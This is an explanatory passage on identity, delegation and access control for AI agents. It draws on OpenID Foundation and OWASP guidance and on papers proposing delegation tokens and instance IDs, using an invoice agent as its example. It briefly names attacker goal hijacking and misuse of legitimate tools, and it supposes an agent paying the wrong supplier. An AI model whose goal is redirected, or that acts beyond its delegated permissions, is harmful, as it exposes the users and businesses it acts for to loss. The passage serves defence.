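The OpenID Foundation's 2025 paper recommends established protocols such as OAuth and clear rules for managing agents from creation to removal, according to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*. For the invoice agent, that means a register, delegated access and an end date. The paper sets out an agenda for the harder problems, including chains of delegation, but doesn't offer finished solutions. In a March 2026 reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between what people expect agent systems to do and what developers have built.

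OWASP has separate lists of risks for non-human identities and for agents. The first includes improper offboarding, excessive permissions, long-lived secrets and the reuse of one identity for several purposes. All four apply to the old bot account that the invoice company gave its agent. The list for agents, published in December 2025, adds risks such as an attacker changing an agent's goal, the misuse of legitimate tools and people trusting an agent too much. In it, OWASP also advises against giving agents more autonomy than they need.

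A company could use the two lists together to check for anything it has forgotten. But a ranking of risks doesn't measure how well the remedies work, and a company that has dealt with every item may still have an agent that pays the wrong supplier.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific way to record who an agent is working for. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, using one token to identify the user, another to identify the agent and a third to record what the user has allowed the agent to do. The paper also suggests turning permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that a computer can enforce. Maria might write "pay the usual office suppliers", and software would turn that into a list of suppliers and amounts. She would still have to check that the list matched what she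 meant, because an error would give the agent the wrong permissions with her apparent consent.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session, an identifier linked to information that other people can look up. If the invoice agent sent a supplier strange messages, the supplier could find out whom to contact or how to get the agent shut down. Neither paper measures how its proposals affect incidents. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of losses at organisations that use such controls for agents and at similar ones that don't.

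An ID also helps outsiders only if the agent presents it, and the Medicare portal accepted anonymous visitors. Services Australia could have required every agent to present an ID, but it would then have needed a way to tell an agent that didn't present one from a person looking up health statistics.
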